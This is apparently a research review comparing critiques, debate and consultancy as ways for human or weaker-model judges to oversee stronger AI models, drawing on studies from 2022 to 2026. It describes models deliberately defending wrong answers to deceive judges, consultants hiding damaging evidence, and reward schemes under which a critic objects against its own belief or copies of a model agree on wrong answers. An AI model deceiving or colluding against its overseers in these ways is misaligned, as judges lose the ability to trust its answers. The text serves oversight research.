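The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if time runs out before the score is high enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim then has at most a δ chance of ever being accepted, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. The score measures how unlikely a false claim would be to pass that many checks, not the probability that the claim is true.

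In the schedule example, q is 0.95. With δ = 5%, the rule requires the same 59 checks if the organiser is perfect, and 66 if the organiser performs only 90% of checks correctly.

The effect on sound schedules is much worse, because each extra check is another chance to misread a correct record. Even if the model always supplies the right records, the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule after 66 checks is 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.1%. To guarantee an 80% chance, the organiser would have to make fewer than four mistakes per thousand checks. The guaranteed chance is even lower in Zhang and colleagues' own example, a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements, where an organiser with 90% reliability needs 332 passed checks.

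A critique that names a conflict leaves the same organiser only one check to perform, so the organiser catches a real conflict at least 90% of the time and accepts a false objection to a sound schedule at most 10% of the time.

Random checks work much better when a single error affects many of them. To verify the product of two 20 × 20 matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones. If any entry is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. Under assumed figures for effort and reliability, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication limits this chance only to 6.2%, because the person is more likely to make a mistake in one long calculation.

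No one has measured whether people are this reliable. An average from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because c has to hold for any answer the model might give, including an accurate one presented confusingly. Zhang and colleagues' tests used only AI models, and the judge model generated questions freely instead of following the rule.

In two of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them in 6.1% and 9.1% of cases. On the harder questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet wasn't told to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a revision and only 25% of its right ones. A judge that can question a model still needs to know how likely a wrong answer is to fail each check.

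### What a lone critic can and can't prove

A critic that names a checkable flaw needs no opponent to keep it honest, even when the check depends on human judgement. The judge could also do without an opponent when a flaw is too big to check in full, by asking the critic random questions. For instance, if a critic objects that most of 10,000 emails are irrelevant, the judge could test the objection using one of the protocols for robust computations, with the critic as the adviser.

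A written critique doesn't allow this, because the critic chooses all the evidence and the judge can't ask for more. The judge could sample the emails independently, but would then be doing the work without the critic. Letting the judge question the critic is therefore a different change from letting the proposer reply, and for robust claims it can give a guarantee that doesn't rely on the proposer.

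The judge can combine a critic with random checks before accepting an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing questions that follow up on suspicions with random draws from the full list, and a critic could supply the suspicions. If each check is equally likely to be the critic's choice or a random draw, a perfect organiser with 20 requirements needs 119 passed checks, instead of 59 with random draws alone, because the rule gives no credit for requirements the critic picked. But if an honest critic knows about the conflict, the review ends the first time the critic gets to choose.

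The random draws work only if the judge commits to a complete list of requirements before the model answers any questions. Such a list exists for a conference schedule, but usually not for an essay or a large codebase.

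## Do people judge better with critiques, single-turn debates or consultancies?

For a summary or an essay, a critic helps mainly by pointing out flaws the reader would have missed. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's critiques do this. They asked people to read a summary of one aspect of a text and list every flaw they could find. For each summary, one person worked alone while another saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Both could read the source text, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, and neither had a time limit.

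People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws in about the same time. Without critiques, people found flaws in 54% of the summaries written by the model and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 78% and 4.9 with critiques.

None of this shows that the critiques helped, because a reader who believes false objections will also list more flaws and give lower ratings. To test whether critiques help readers find real flaws, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. These writers then checked whether the readers had found it. Readers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

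The writers also judged whether each of the readers' other objections was valid. The valid share was 71% with critiques and 73% without, so the critiques didn't make readers noticeably less careful. But with critiques, valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the two shares imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. If a single objection were enough to reject an answer, the increase in invalid objections could matter a lot.

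This check covered only summaries with a planted flaw, so it shows that critiques help people catch flawed answers, but not how often critiques lead people to reject sound ones. A judge's overall accuracy depends on both. One critique would probably have helped less than eight did, since people in an earlier trial listed 0.74 flaws per summary with no help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

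### Arguing about a story the judge can skim

Single-turn debate did worse in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), which used people instead of models as advisers. Experienced freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for the right or wrong answer to a question, in at most 500 characters plus one to three short quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They all had the story, but some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments.

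Accuracy varied with how the experimenters had picked the wrong answer. They chose answers that had misled people in a hurry, that careful readers had called the most tempting, or both.

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
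| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, people did best with the quotations alone. The title's claim that debate doesn't help therefore applies only to the arguments. The quotations are also part of the debate, and people who saw the whole debate did slightly better than people who had only the story.

Many of the crowdworkers may have barely read the arguments. Their median time was 54 seconds with quotations and 57 seconds with both quotations and arguments, although the arguments could add as many as 1,000 characters. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers reported ignoring the arguments, at least after a while, because they didn't trust them. However, workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

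Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by commissioning a counter-argument to each argument, creating a short multi-turn debate. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 72.8% of the time after reading the arguments and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. The differences weren't statistically significant.

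In these figures, abstaining counts as not being right. When the experimenters changed the bonuses so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time with or without the arguments.

The counter-arguments weren't obviously bad. When the researchers rated a sample of them out of ten, those supporting the right answer averaged 7.9 and those supporting the wrong answer averaged 7.1. Most clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. The honest side's small advantage in quality didn't help the judges.

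The questions may be part of the reason. The researchers noticed that some had one plainly false answer, while others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and couldn't be settled by refutation because both answers were defensible.

### When the judge can't read the story

Michael and colleagues used similar questions in 2023 but hid the story from the judge, who saw only what the advisers wrote and quoted. With human advisers, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies.

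When GPT-4 argued, however, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises this and later experiments as showing that judges are less accurate under assigned consultancy than under debate, but that wasn't true with GPT-4.

The reason seems to be that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it defended the right one (74%). Consultancy is therefore most dangerous when the consultant is good at arguing for false claims, and an experiment with a weak consultant will make it look safer than it is.

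Michael and colleagues assigned one or more causes to every human session in which the judge was wrong. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but they left out the passages that would have hurt their case, and there was no opponent to supply them.

The failed debates had different causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply, effectively judging a single-turn debate. These percentages indicate which problems are common, but they are imprecise because they come from only about 25 failures under each protocol.

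Debate's ten-point advantage is also less certain than the p-value suggests. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't introduce consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime. The p-value calculation assumes that sessions were independent, but the same 19 people took part in many of them and some sessions used the same story. The researchers partly checked for these problems, but a repeat with random assignment would be more convincing.

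A critic could also mislead a judge by leaving out evidence. For example, it could object that a summary contradicts the text and quote one sentence, but omit the next, which explains the apparent contradiction. The readers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment could have looked up the next sentence, so the finding about hidden evidence applies to critiques only when the judge can't see, or won't look at, what the critic has seen.

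### Human judges since 2025

The advisers in those experiments were people or models that are now several generations old, and the judges had no reason to favour either answer. In practice, a judge often knows which answer the model prefers and that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues recreated this situation with 192 people in the first of the two studies in *Confirmation Bias* (2025). Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, and then discussed each one with GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a single-turn debate.

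Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had only the discussion, but the planned tests showed no reliable benefit. Anyone who had accepted all the model's answers would have scored 75%.

People also treated the model differently after reading both arguments, which the averages do not show. An exploratory analysis found that these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong. They were also less likely to follow the model overall, and the study found no significant evidence that this depended on whether the model was right. The arguments may therefore have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critique could easily have the same effect, since it gives the reader only the case against the answer. Extra scepticism helps when most answers are wrong, but it does harm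 when the model is usually right.

The second study tested something closer to self-critique. People researched GPT-4's long answers online, and half the participants also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

The newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, which played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before and after the debate or consultancy. The experimenters arranged the groups so that about half of the participants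 started with a false belief about the general topic.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while under assigned consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. These results compare each group with its own earlier answers, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower. When only the final answers are compared, 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy, a difference of about nine points that could easily be due to chance.

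Two more groups read debates before discussing them with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant. Across the three groups, the average gain from reading a debate was about ten points. The debates probably helped, but people were still right only slightly more often than chance. Carro and colleagues also found that people who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

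Recent evidence about critiques comes mainly from scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged 92.3% of the points made by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct. The rate was 6 to 10 percentage points lower for three AI reviewers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the AI reviewers raised more significant issues.

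*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from a large AI conference that added AI reviews to the human ones. Among the people who ran the reviewing, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Today's critics are evidently useful on much harder material than the summaries of 2022. But neither the scientists' ratings of critiques nor this survey of opinions shows whether AI reviews led to better decisions about which papers to accept.

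### Why did critiques help when single-turn debate didn't?

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Experiment | Advisers | What else the judge had | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, critiques | A 2022 model | The source text | No help | Planted flaws found: 27% → 45% |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate | Human writers | The story, for 90 seconds | Quotations without arguments | Right answers: 73% → 72% (half the questions) |
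| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn debate | Human writers | The story, for 5 minutes | Quotations without arguments | Right answers: 75% → 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, multi-turn debate | Skilled human debaters | Nothing | Assigned consultancy | Right answers: 74% → 84% |
| Recchia and colleagues, single-turn debate | GPT-3.5 | A discussion with the model | The discussion alone | Right answers: 69% → 73% |
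| Carro and colleagues, multi-turn debate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | The same people's earlier answers | Right answers: 41% → 58% |

Part of the contrast comes from the comparison groups. Saunders and colleagues compared having critiques with having no help, whereas Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with quotations the debaters had picked out. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to its place in the story, and much of a good critique's value to a reader is in pointing to the relevant passage. On half the questions, quotations raised accuracy by 5.3 points over the story alone.

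A person choosing between two answers is right half the time just by guessing, so accuracy rises by less than the share of people who know the answer. If everyone either knows the answer or guesses, 68.0% accuracy means that 36% of people know the answer, and 73.3% means that about 47% do. The quotations therefore raised accuracy by 5.3 points but raised the share of people who know the answer by about 11 points, which is not so far from the 18-point gain in finding planted flaws.

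But guessing can't explain why the arguments added nothing to the quotations. On the same assumption, an 18-point gain in knowledge would have raised accuracy by nine points. The single-turn experiment had well over a thousand questions with three judgements of each, so it would almost certainly have detected a gain of that size.

A more important difference is between finding a flaw and reaching the right verdict. Saunders and colleagues' readers got credit for naming the planted flaw whatever else they wrote, while a judge in a debate has to decide which points matter. Before settling on flaw-finding, Saunders and colleagues had asked people to choose the better of two answers, and the model's critiques produced only small gains that were within the noise. This is the best evidence that the outcome measured explains some of the contrast, because the team and the kind of help were the same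 in both tasks.

Critiques written by people did significantly improve those choices, so critiques can lead to better verdicts if they are good enough. The test may also have understated the benefit, because a choice counted as correct if it agreed with a group of five people who had no critiques. A reader who noticed a flaw that the five had missed would have lost credit.

Time limits are a weaker explanation. In pilots for the single-turn experiment, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference to judges who saw the arguments, and the two-turn version still failed with a limit of five minutes. Saunders and colleagues' readers had no time limit, but took only about six minutes per summary in the earlier trial.

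The debaters were not too weak either. Parrish and colleagues hired experienced writers, while people found the 2022 model's critiques helpful substantially less often than human ones. But the single-turn experiment paid writers more for misleading judges. A writer earned 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer the writer had defended, and only 10 cents for a right one. Saunders and colleagues' critic had no such incentive because it was only trained to imitate human critiques. Its critiques may therefore have been more useful because they were honest attempts to help, and a critic trained to persuade might lose that advantage.

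Michael and colleagues' judges did better with two opposed advisers than with one, which is evidence against the idea that people in general find it hard to weigh two opposed arguments. Those judges couldn't read the story, so they depended on the advisers for everything they knew about it. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, so an argument helped them only if it was more useful than spending the same time reading.

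One possible explanation for all the experiments from 2022 and 2023 is that people benefit mainly from seeing the right piece of evidence, and much less from the prose around it. A critique points the reader to a flaw, a quotation points the judge to a passage, and a second debater supplies the passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. If this is right, a single critique could provide most of the benefit of a debate when the judge can read the source.

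Michael and colleagues suggest that debate instead succeeds because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. Their judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though the debaters quoted less than the consultants. If they are right, a critique without a reply has an important weakness even when the judge has the source, because nobody has had the chance to refute it.

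The existing data don't distinguish between these explanations, because Michael and colleagues had no group that saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Adding that group, and another that saw one answer with a critique of it, would show how much each part contributes. Some answers would have to be sound and others flawed, and the judges would have to give a verdict as well as name any flaw, so that an experimenter could tell whether they judged better or were only more suspicious.

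## With model judges, does one critique do as much as a debate?

Model judges make it easy to test a judge on the same questions with and without each part of a debate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each and about five million model calls in total. Each question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. It also served as a judge, as did three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

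Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task, although the main text and an appendix differ on whether the difference was significant for the one task with images. Whether debate beat no help depended on what the judge could see. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article each question was about, and debate helped every judge on these tasks except Gemma 7B, the weakest. All the judges did even better when they could read the article themselves.

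Critics often comment on material the judge can also see, so the five text tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, are a closer match to critique. On those tasks, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate with a debate.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates from these tasks that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about formal logic, and the judge made a logical error of its own in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, so in those cases the judge had a valid critique and failed to use it.

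In open consultancy, the consultant's answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and the judge was equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Roger's argument for open consultancy relies on the expert choosing the side it can argue best. Kenton and colleagues' consultants didn't choose a side, so this result doesn't refute his argument. The researchers took consultancies with assigned answers and kept those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. In open debate, where a second model had to oppose that answer, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

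Cutting debates from three turns to one made no significant difference. But in a one-turn debate, neither debater has read the other's argument. To test whether one critique can replace a debate, researchers would have to end the exchange right after a critic has read the answer and responded to it.

### Four ways to present the same answer

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal ran that comparison in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). A stronger model proposes an answer, a copy of it acts as a free critic, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is correct. They began with two sets of problems, CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2. CodeContests+ consists of programming-contest problems, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. In ARC-AGI-2, a model has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In June 2026 they added mathematics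 problems with a single final answer.

The judge saw the problem and the proposer's answer in four conditions: with nothing else, with further speeches in which the proposer defended the answer (open consultancy), with one critique, or with a full debate. The full debate began with the same critique, and then the proposer and the critic replied to each other. The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect.

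| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
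| Grids | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and grids, full debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points (a point is 0.01 of macro-F1) for three of the five pairings. One of those gains fell to about 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairings showed no significant gain. On mathematics, Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped two of the three pairings.

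The right baseline for deciding whether to add a critique is the judge reading the answer alone, not open consultancy. Against that baseline, one critique gained 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0 points for the three pairings that did well on code and grids. On mathematics it gained about 7 points for the larger Qwen models and nothing for gpt-oss. Debate had beaten consultancy by 6 points for gpt-oss, but the proposer's defence of its answer had lowered the judge's score from 0.750 to 0.682, and debate only reversed that drop.

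### Is the gain an effect of the scoring?

When the judge gives a verdict on every answer, the two F1 scores that macro-F1 averages are

```
F1 for right answers  =  2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + all mistakes)
F1 for wrong answers  =  2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + all mistakes)
```

The published percentages imply that 72 of Opus 4.6's 119 grid answers were right. Under open consultancy, the judge accepted 69 of those and rejected 14 of the 47 wrong ones, making 36 mistakes. Its F1 scores were 0.79 for right answers and 0.44 for wrong ones, which average to 0.615. With a full debate, it accepted 71 right answers and rejected 25 wrong ones, making 23 mistakes, and the average rose to 0.773. Accuracy rose less, from 70% to 81%, because it gives less weight to the wrong answers, which are the minority.

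In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments suspected that this measure favours debate. Judges who split their verdicts evenly tend to get higher F1 scores, and consultancy makes judges agree too often, so debate could score better even if the judges in both setups were guessing.

Elasky and colleagues answered with a calculation for the larger Qwen models on code. The judge accepted 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. Judges that accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but the actual difference was 14. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on this measure, however often it accepts. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14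 points for the three pairings, so the difference in acceptance rates doesn't explain the gain.

One example in their reply is mistaken, though. They said the Opus judge always agreed with the consultant and scored 0.378. A judge that accepted every answer would get about that score, but the judge they tested rejected 17 of the 119 answers and scored 0.615.

The types of mistake are more informative than the averages. The three pairings that gained had the following numbers of false acceptances and false rejections per 100 answers.

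| Stronger model, task | Answer alone | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, code: false acceptances | 17.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code: false rejections | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, grids: false acceptances | 13.3 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, grids: false rejections | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6, grids: false acceptances | 16.0 | 27.7 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
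| Opus 4.6, grids: false rejections | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Elasky and colleagues emphasise that debate reduces false acceptances, and it does so in all three cases when compared with consultancy. However, the Opus judge accepted slightly more wrong answers than when it saw the answer alone. This judge could solve only 29% of the puzzles on its own and had been rejecting many right answers. The critique helped mainly by endorsing those answers, which a critic forced to argue against them could not have done.

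On the grids, the proposer's defence also reduced false rejections, since an explanation of the rule makes a right answer easier to recognise, but it made wrong answers more convincing too. A single critique from a free critic reduced false rejections even more than the defence did and led to far fewer false acceptances.

### Why did the replies change so little?

For the three pairings that gained, the judge reached the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems. The differences in macro-F1 were about one point in either direction and not significant. A single critique also uses fewer tokens, the word fragments that models process. For the larger Qwen models on code, it took about 31,000 tokens per problem, compared with 60,000 for the full debate.

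These percentages may understate how much replies matter, because the critic agreed with most answers and left nothing to argue about. It objected to 30% of Gemini's answers, 23% of Qwen's and 21% of Opus's. In the Qwen experiment, the replies changed 36 of 976 verdicts, or 4%. If all 36 were on the roughly 220 answers that the critic objected to, the replies changed 16% of the disputed verdicts. For Opus, the same calculation gives 7 of 25, or 28%. Both figures are upper limits, since the Qwen judge sometimes changed its verdict on an answer that both models had endorsed, because it saw a bug that didn't exist.

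The changes didn't help, whatever the true share is. Of the Qwen judge's 36 changes, 22 were from rejecting to accepting and 14 the other way, and its error rate rose by 0.8 points.

A reply is most obviously useful when the critic has objected to a right answer. These critics objected to only 1 of Gemini's 75 right answers, 2 of Opus's 72 and about 34 of Qwen's 719, whereas a forced critic would have objected to all of them. The result therefore shows that replies add little when the critic is free to agree and mostly does so correctly. It is much weaker evidence about forced critics, whose false objections would give the proposer far more to correct.

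Kenton and colleagues, whose debaters had to take opposite sides, had also found that extra turns made no difference, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to free critics. However, both teams only prompted their models, and Elasky and colleagues point out that models trained in debate might learn to use later turns better. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues measures whether replies improve verdicts on existing answers, and can't show how training with replies would affect a proposer.

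### Would a second consultant do as well?

A debate involves two models, so its advantage over consultancy could come from the extra computation and text. Elasky and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this on code with the two Qwen pairings. Two consultants each wrote and defended their own program without seeing the other's, and the judge gave a verdict on each program. For the larger models, macro-F1 was 0.695 with one consultant and 0.717 with two, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24). For the smaller models, it fell from 0.694 with one consultant to 0.638 with two (p = 0.003).

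We can learn much only from the larger pairing, because debate produced no gain in the smaller one. In the larger pairing, a second defender didn't provide the benefit that the critic did.

This test differs from Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for two opposing answers and gives one verdict. Elasky and colleagues' consultants might both have written correct programs, or made the same mistake, and neither had a reason to argue against the other. So their result is consistent with the earlier finding that hearing both sides provides most of debate's benefit. It suggests that the second model has to examine the first model's answer, or at least defend a conflicting one.

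### When does a critique help the judge?

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. They reject the simpler explanation that a critic helps because models are better at checking answers than at producing them. The stronger model was better at checking than producing in all five pairings on code and grids, including the two that showed no gain.

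The table below compares scores for the judge reading only the answer, the critic's own verdicts, and the judge reading the critique. The critic's scores are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong verdicts. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own.

| Stronger model, task | Judge alone | Critic | Judge with critique | Checked, answer alone | Checked, with critique |
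|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, grids | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, grids | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61% | 25% |

One of the code problems illustrates both conditions together. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, s. The proposer's program ruled out a total only if it was below n or above a certain maximum. Given only the answer, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, found no fault and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other node is attached directly to the root. With three nodes, the subtree sizes are then 3, 1 and 1, so the total can't be less than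 5. The judge confirmed this, tried the program with n = 3 and s = 3, and correctly rejected it.

Elasky and colleagues describe a case with gpt-oss in which the judge ignored a good critique. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated the program's output. The judge then drew up a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Running one line of the program by hand would have shown that it failed on that input.

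The evidence doesn't show that both conditions are necessary, because they held together for three pairings and failed together for two. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was about 6 points worse than the judge, so the judge might have gained little even if it had checked every objection. The figures for checking are also uncertain, because Claude Opus rated samples of the transcripts and no person has yet verified its ratings. But the fall from 67% to 16% is too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings.

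More worryingly, the judges that improved ended up almost exactly as good as their critics. They might have checked each objection and found that the critic was usually right, or they might have adopted the critic's verdict without checking. In the June version of the post, Elasky and colleagues say the judges were probably rubber-stamping. The judge's recall (the share of a given kind of answer that it recognised) was 0.875 when the larger Qwen critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop must be because the critic tends to be wrong on harder problems.

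If the judge mostly copies the critic's verdict, the critique's reasons have little effect, and using the critic as the judge would give the same result. This would be fine with an honest critic but dangerous with one that deliberately argued for a wrong answer. A further condition that showed the judge only "agree" or "disagree" would help separate the explanations. If the scores stayed the same, the judge wasn't using the reasons.

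### A better judge needs the critic less

Elasky and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions while keeping the larger Qwen models' answers and critiques on code. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, to work through an example and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program. Removing these and similar instructions raised the judge's score from 0.661 to 0.746 when it saw only the answer, but left it at about 0.85 when it also saw a critique. Without a critic, the original instructions had made the judge reject too many correct answers.

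Replacing the judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model that acted as proposer and critic had a similar effect. This judge scored 0.801 with the answer alone and 0.847 with a critique, so the critique's benefit shrank from 18.5 points to 4.6. With both changes, the benefit was 5.7 points, and full debate's advantage over open consultancy fell to 1.9 points, small enough to be due to chance.

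This supports the idea that the critic's advantage over the judge matters. It also makes the original gain look less impressive, since about half of it disappeared with a simpler prompt. But simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition, partly because it then produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

These results all come from five pairings of a critic and a judge from the same model family. One commenter noted that a judge may find arguments from its own family easier to follow, but may also share the critic's blind spots. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely to matter and planned to test critics from other families.

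The tasks also had to have answers that a program could check, which proved difficult. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, but only 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark. Their later review found problems with 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task described a date range as including both ends, but its test rejected programs that counted both. Even if two models agree on a valid program and a judge rightly accepts it, the acceptance is counted as an error when a faulty test rejects the program.

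In mathematics, models often reached the right final answer through reasoning that made no sense. A critic that exposes such reasoning has found a real flaw, but if the judge then rejects the answer, the experiment counts the judge as wrong. Elasky and colleagues suggest that future work grade each reasoning step, which would be fairer to critiques. For research proposals and long essays, where people most need a critic, no one has an answer key for either the conclusions or the reasoning steps.

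### Is a free critic a debater or an assisted grader?

The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected to the word "debate". He said that a protocol with a critic that may agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with extra steps. He accepted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but thought that research on scalable oversight should test models that argue against each other, because otherwise researchers are only comparing ways of prompting a grader.

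Elasky and colleagues agreed that their protocol isn't adversarial. They started from Kenton and colleagues' open debate but, at Kenton's suggestion, let the critic choose its side because this made the comparison with open consultancy fairer. They hope to train models on both versions, although the cost may be high. They also described how they would reward a critic that is free to agree.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
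|---|---|---|
| The critic agrees | No reward for either | Both lose |
| The critic objects | The proposer gains, the critic loses | The critic gains, the proposer loses |

When the two models disagree (the bottom row), the game is zero-sum, as in an ordinary debate, so the critic has a debater's incentives. Only the top row differs. But the rewards don't simply encourage the critic to give its honest opinion. Suppose every gain and loss is 1, the judge is always right, and the critic thinks the answer has a probability p of being right.

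```
expected reward for agreeing   =  −(1 − p)
expected reward for objecting  =  (1 − p) − p  =  1 − 2p
```

Objecting has the higher expected reward whenever p is below two thirds. For a critic that gives the answer a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.4 for agreeing and −0.2 for objecting, so training would push it to object to an answer it rates as probably right. Giving both models a reward of 1 when they agree on a right answer would lower the threshold to one half, since the expected reward for agreeing would then be 2p − 1. If the judge makes mistakes, two copies of a model could also agree on a wrong answer without penalty, as long as the judge accepted it.

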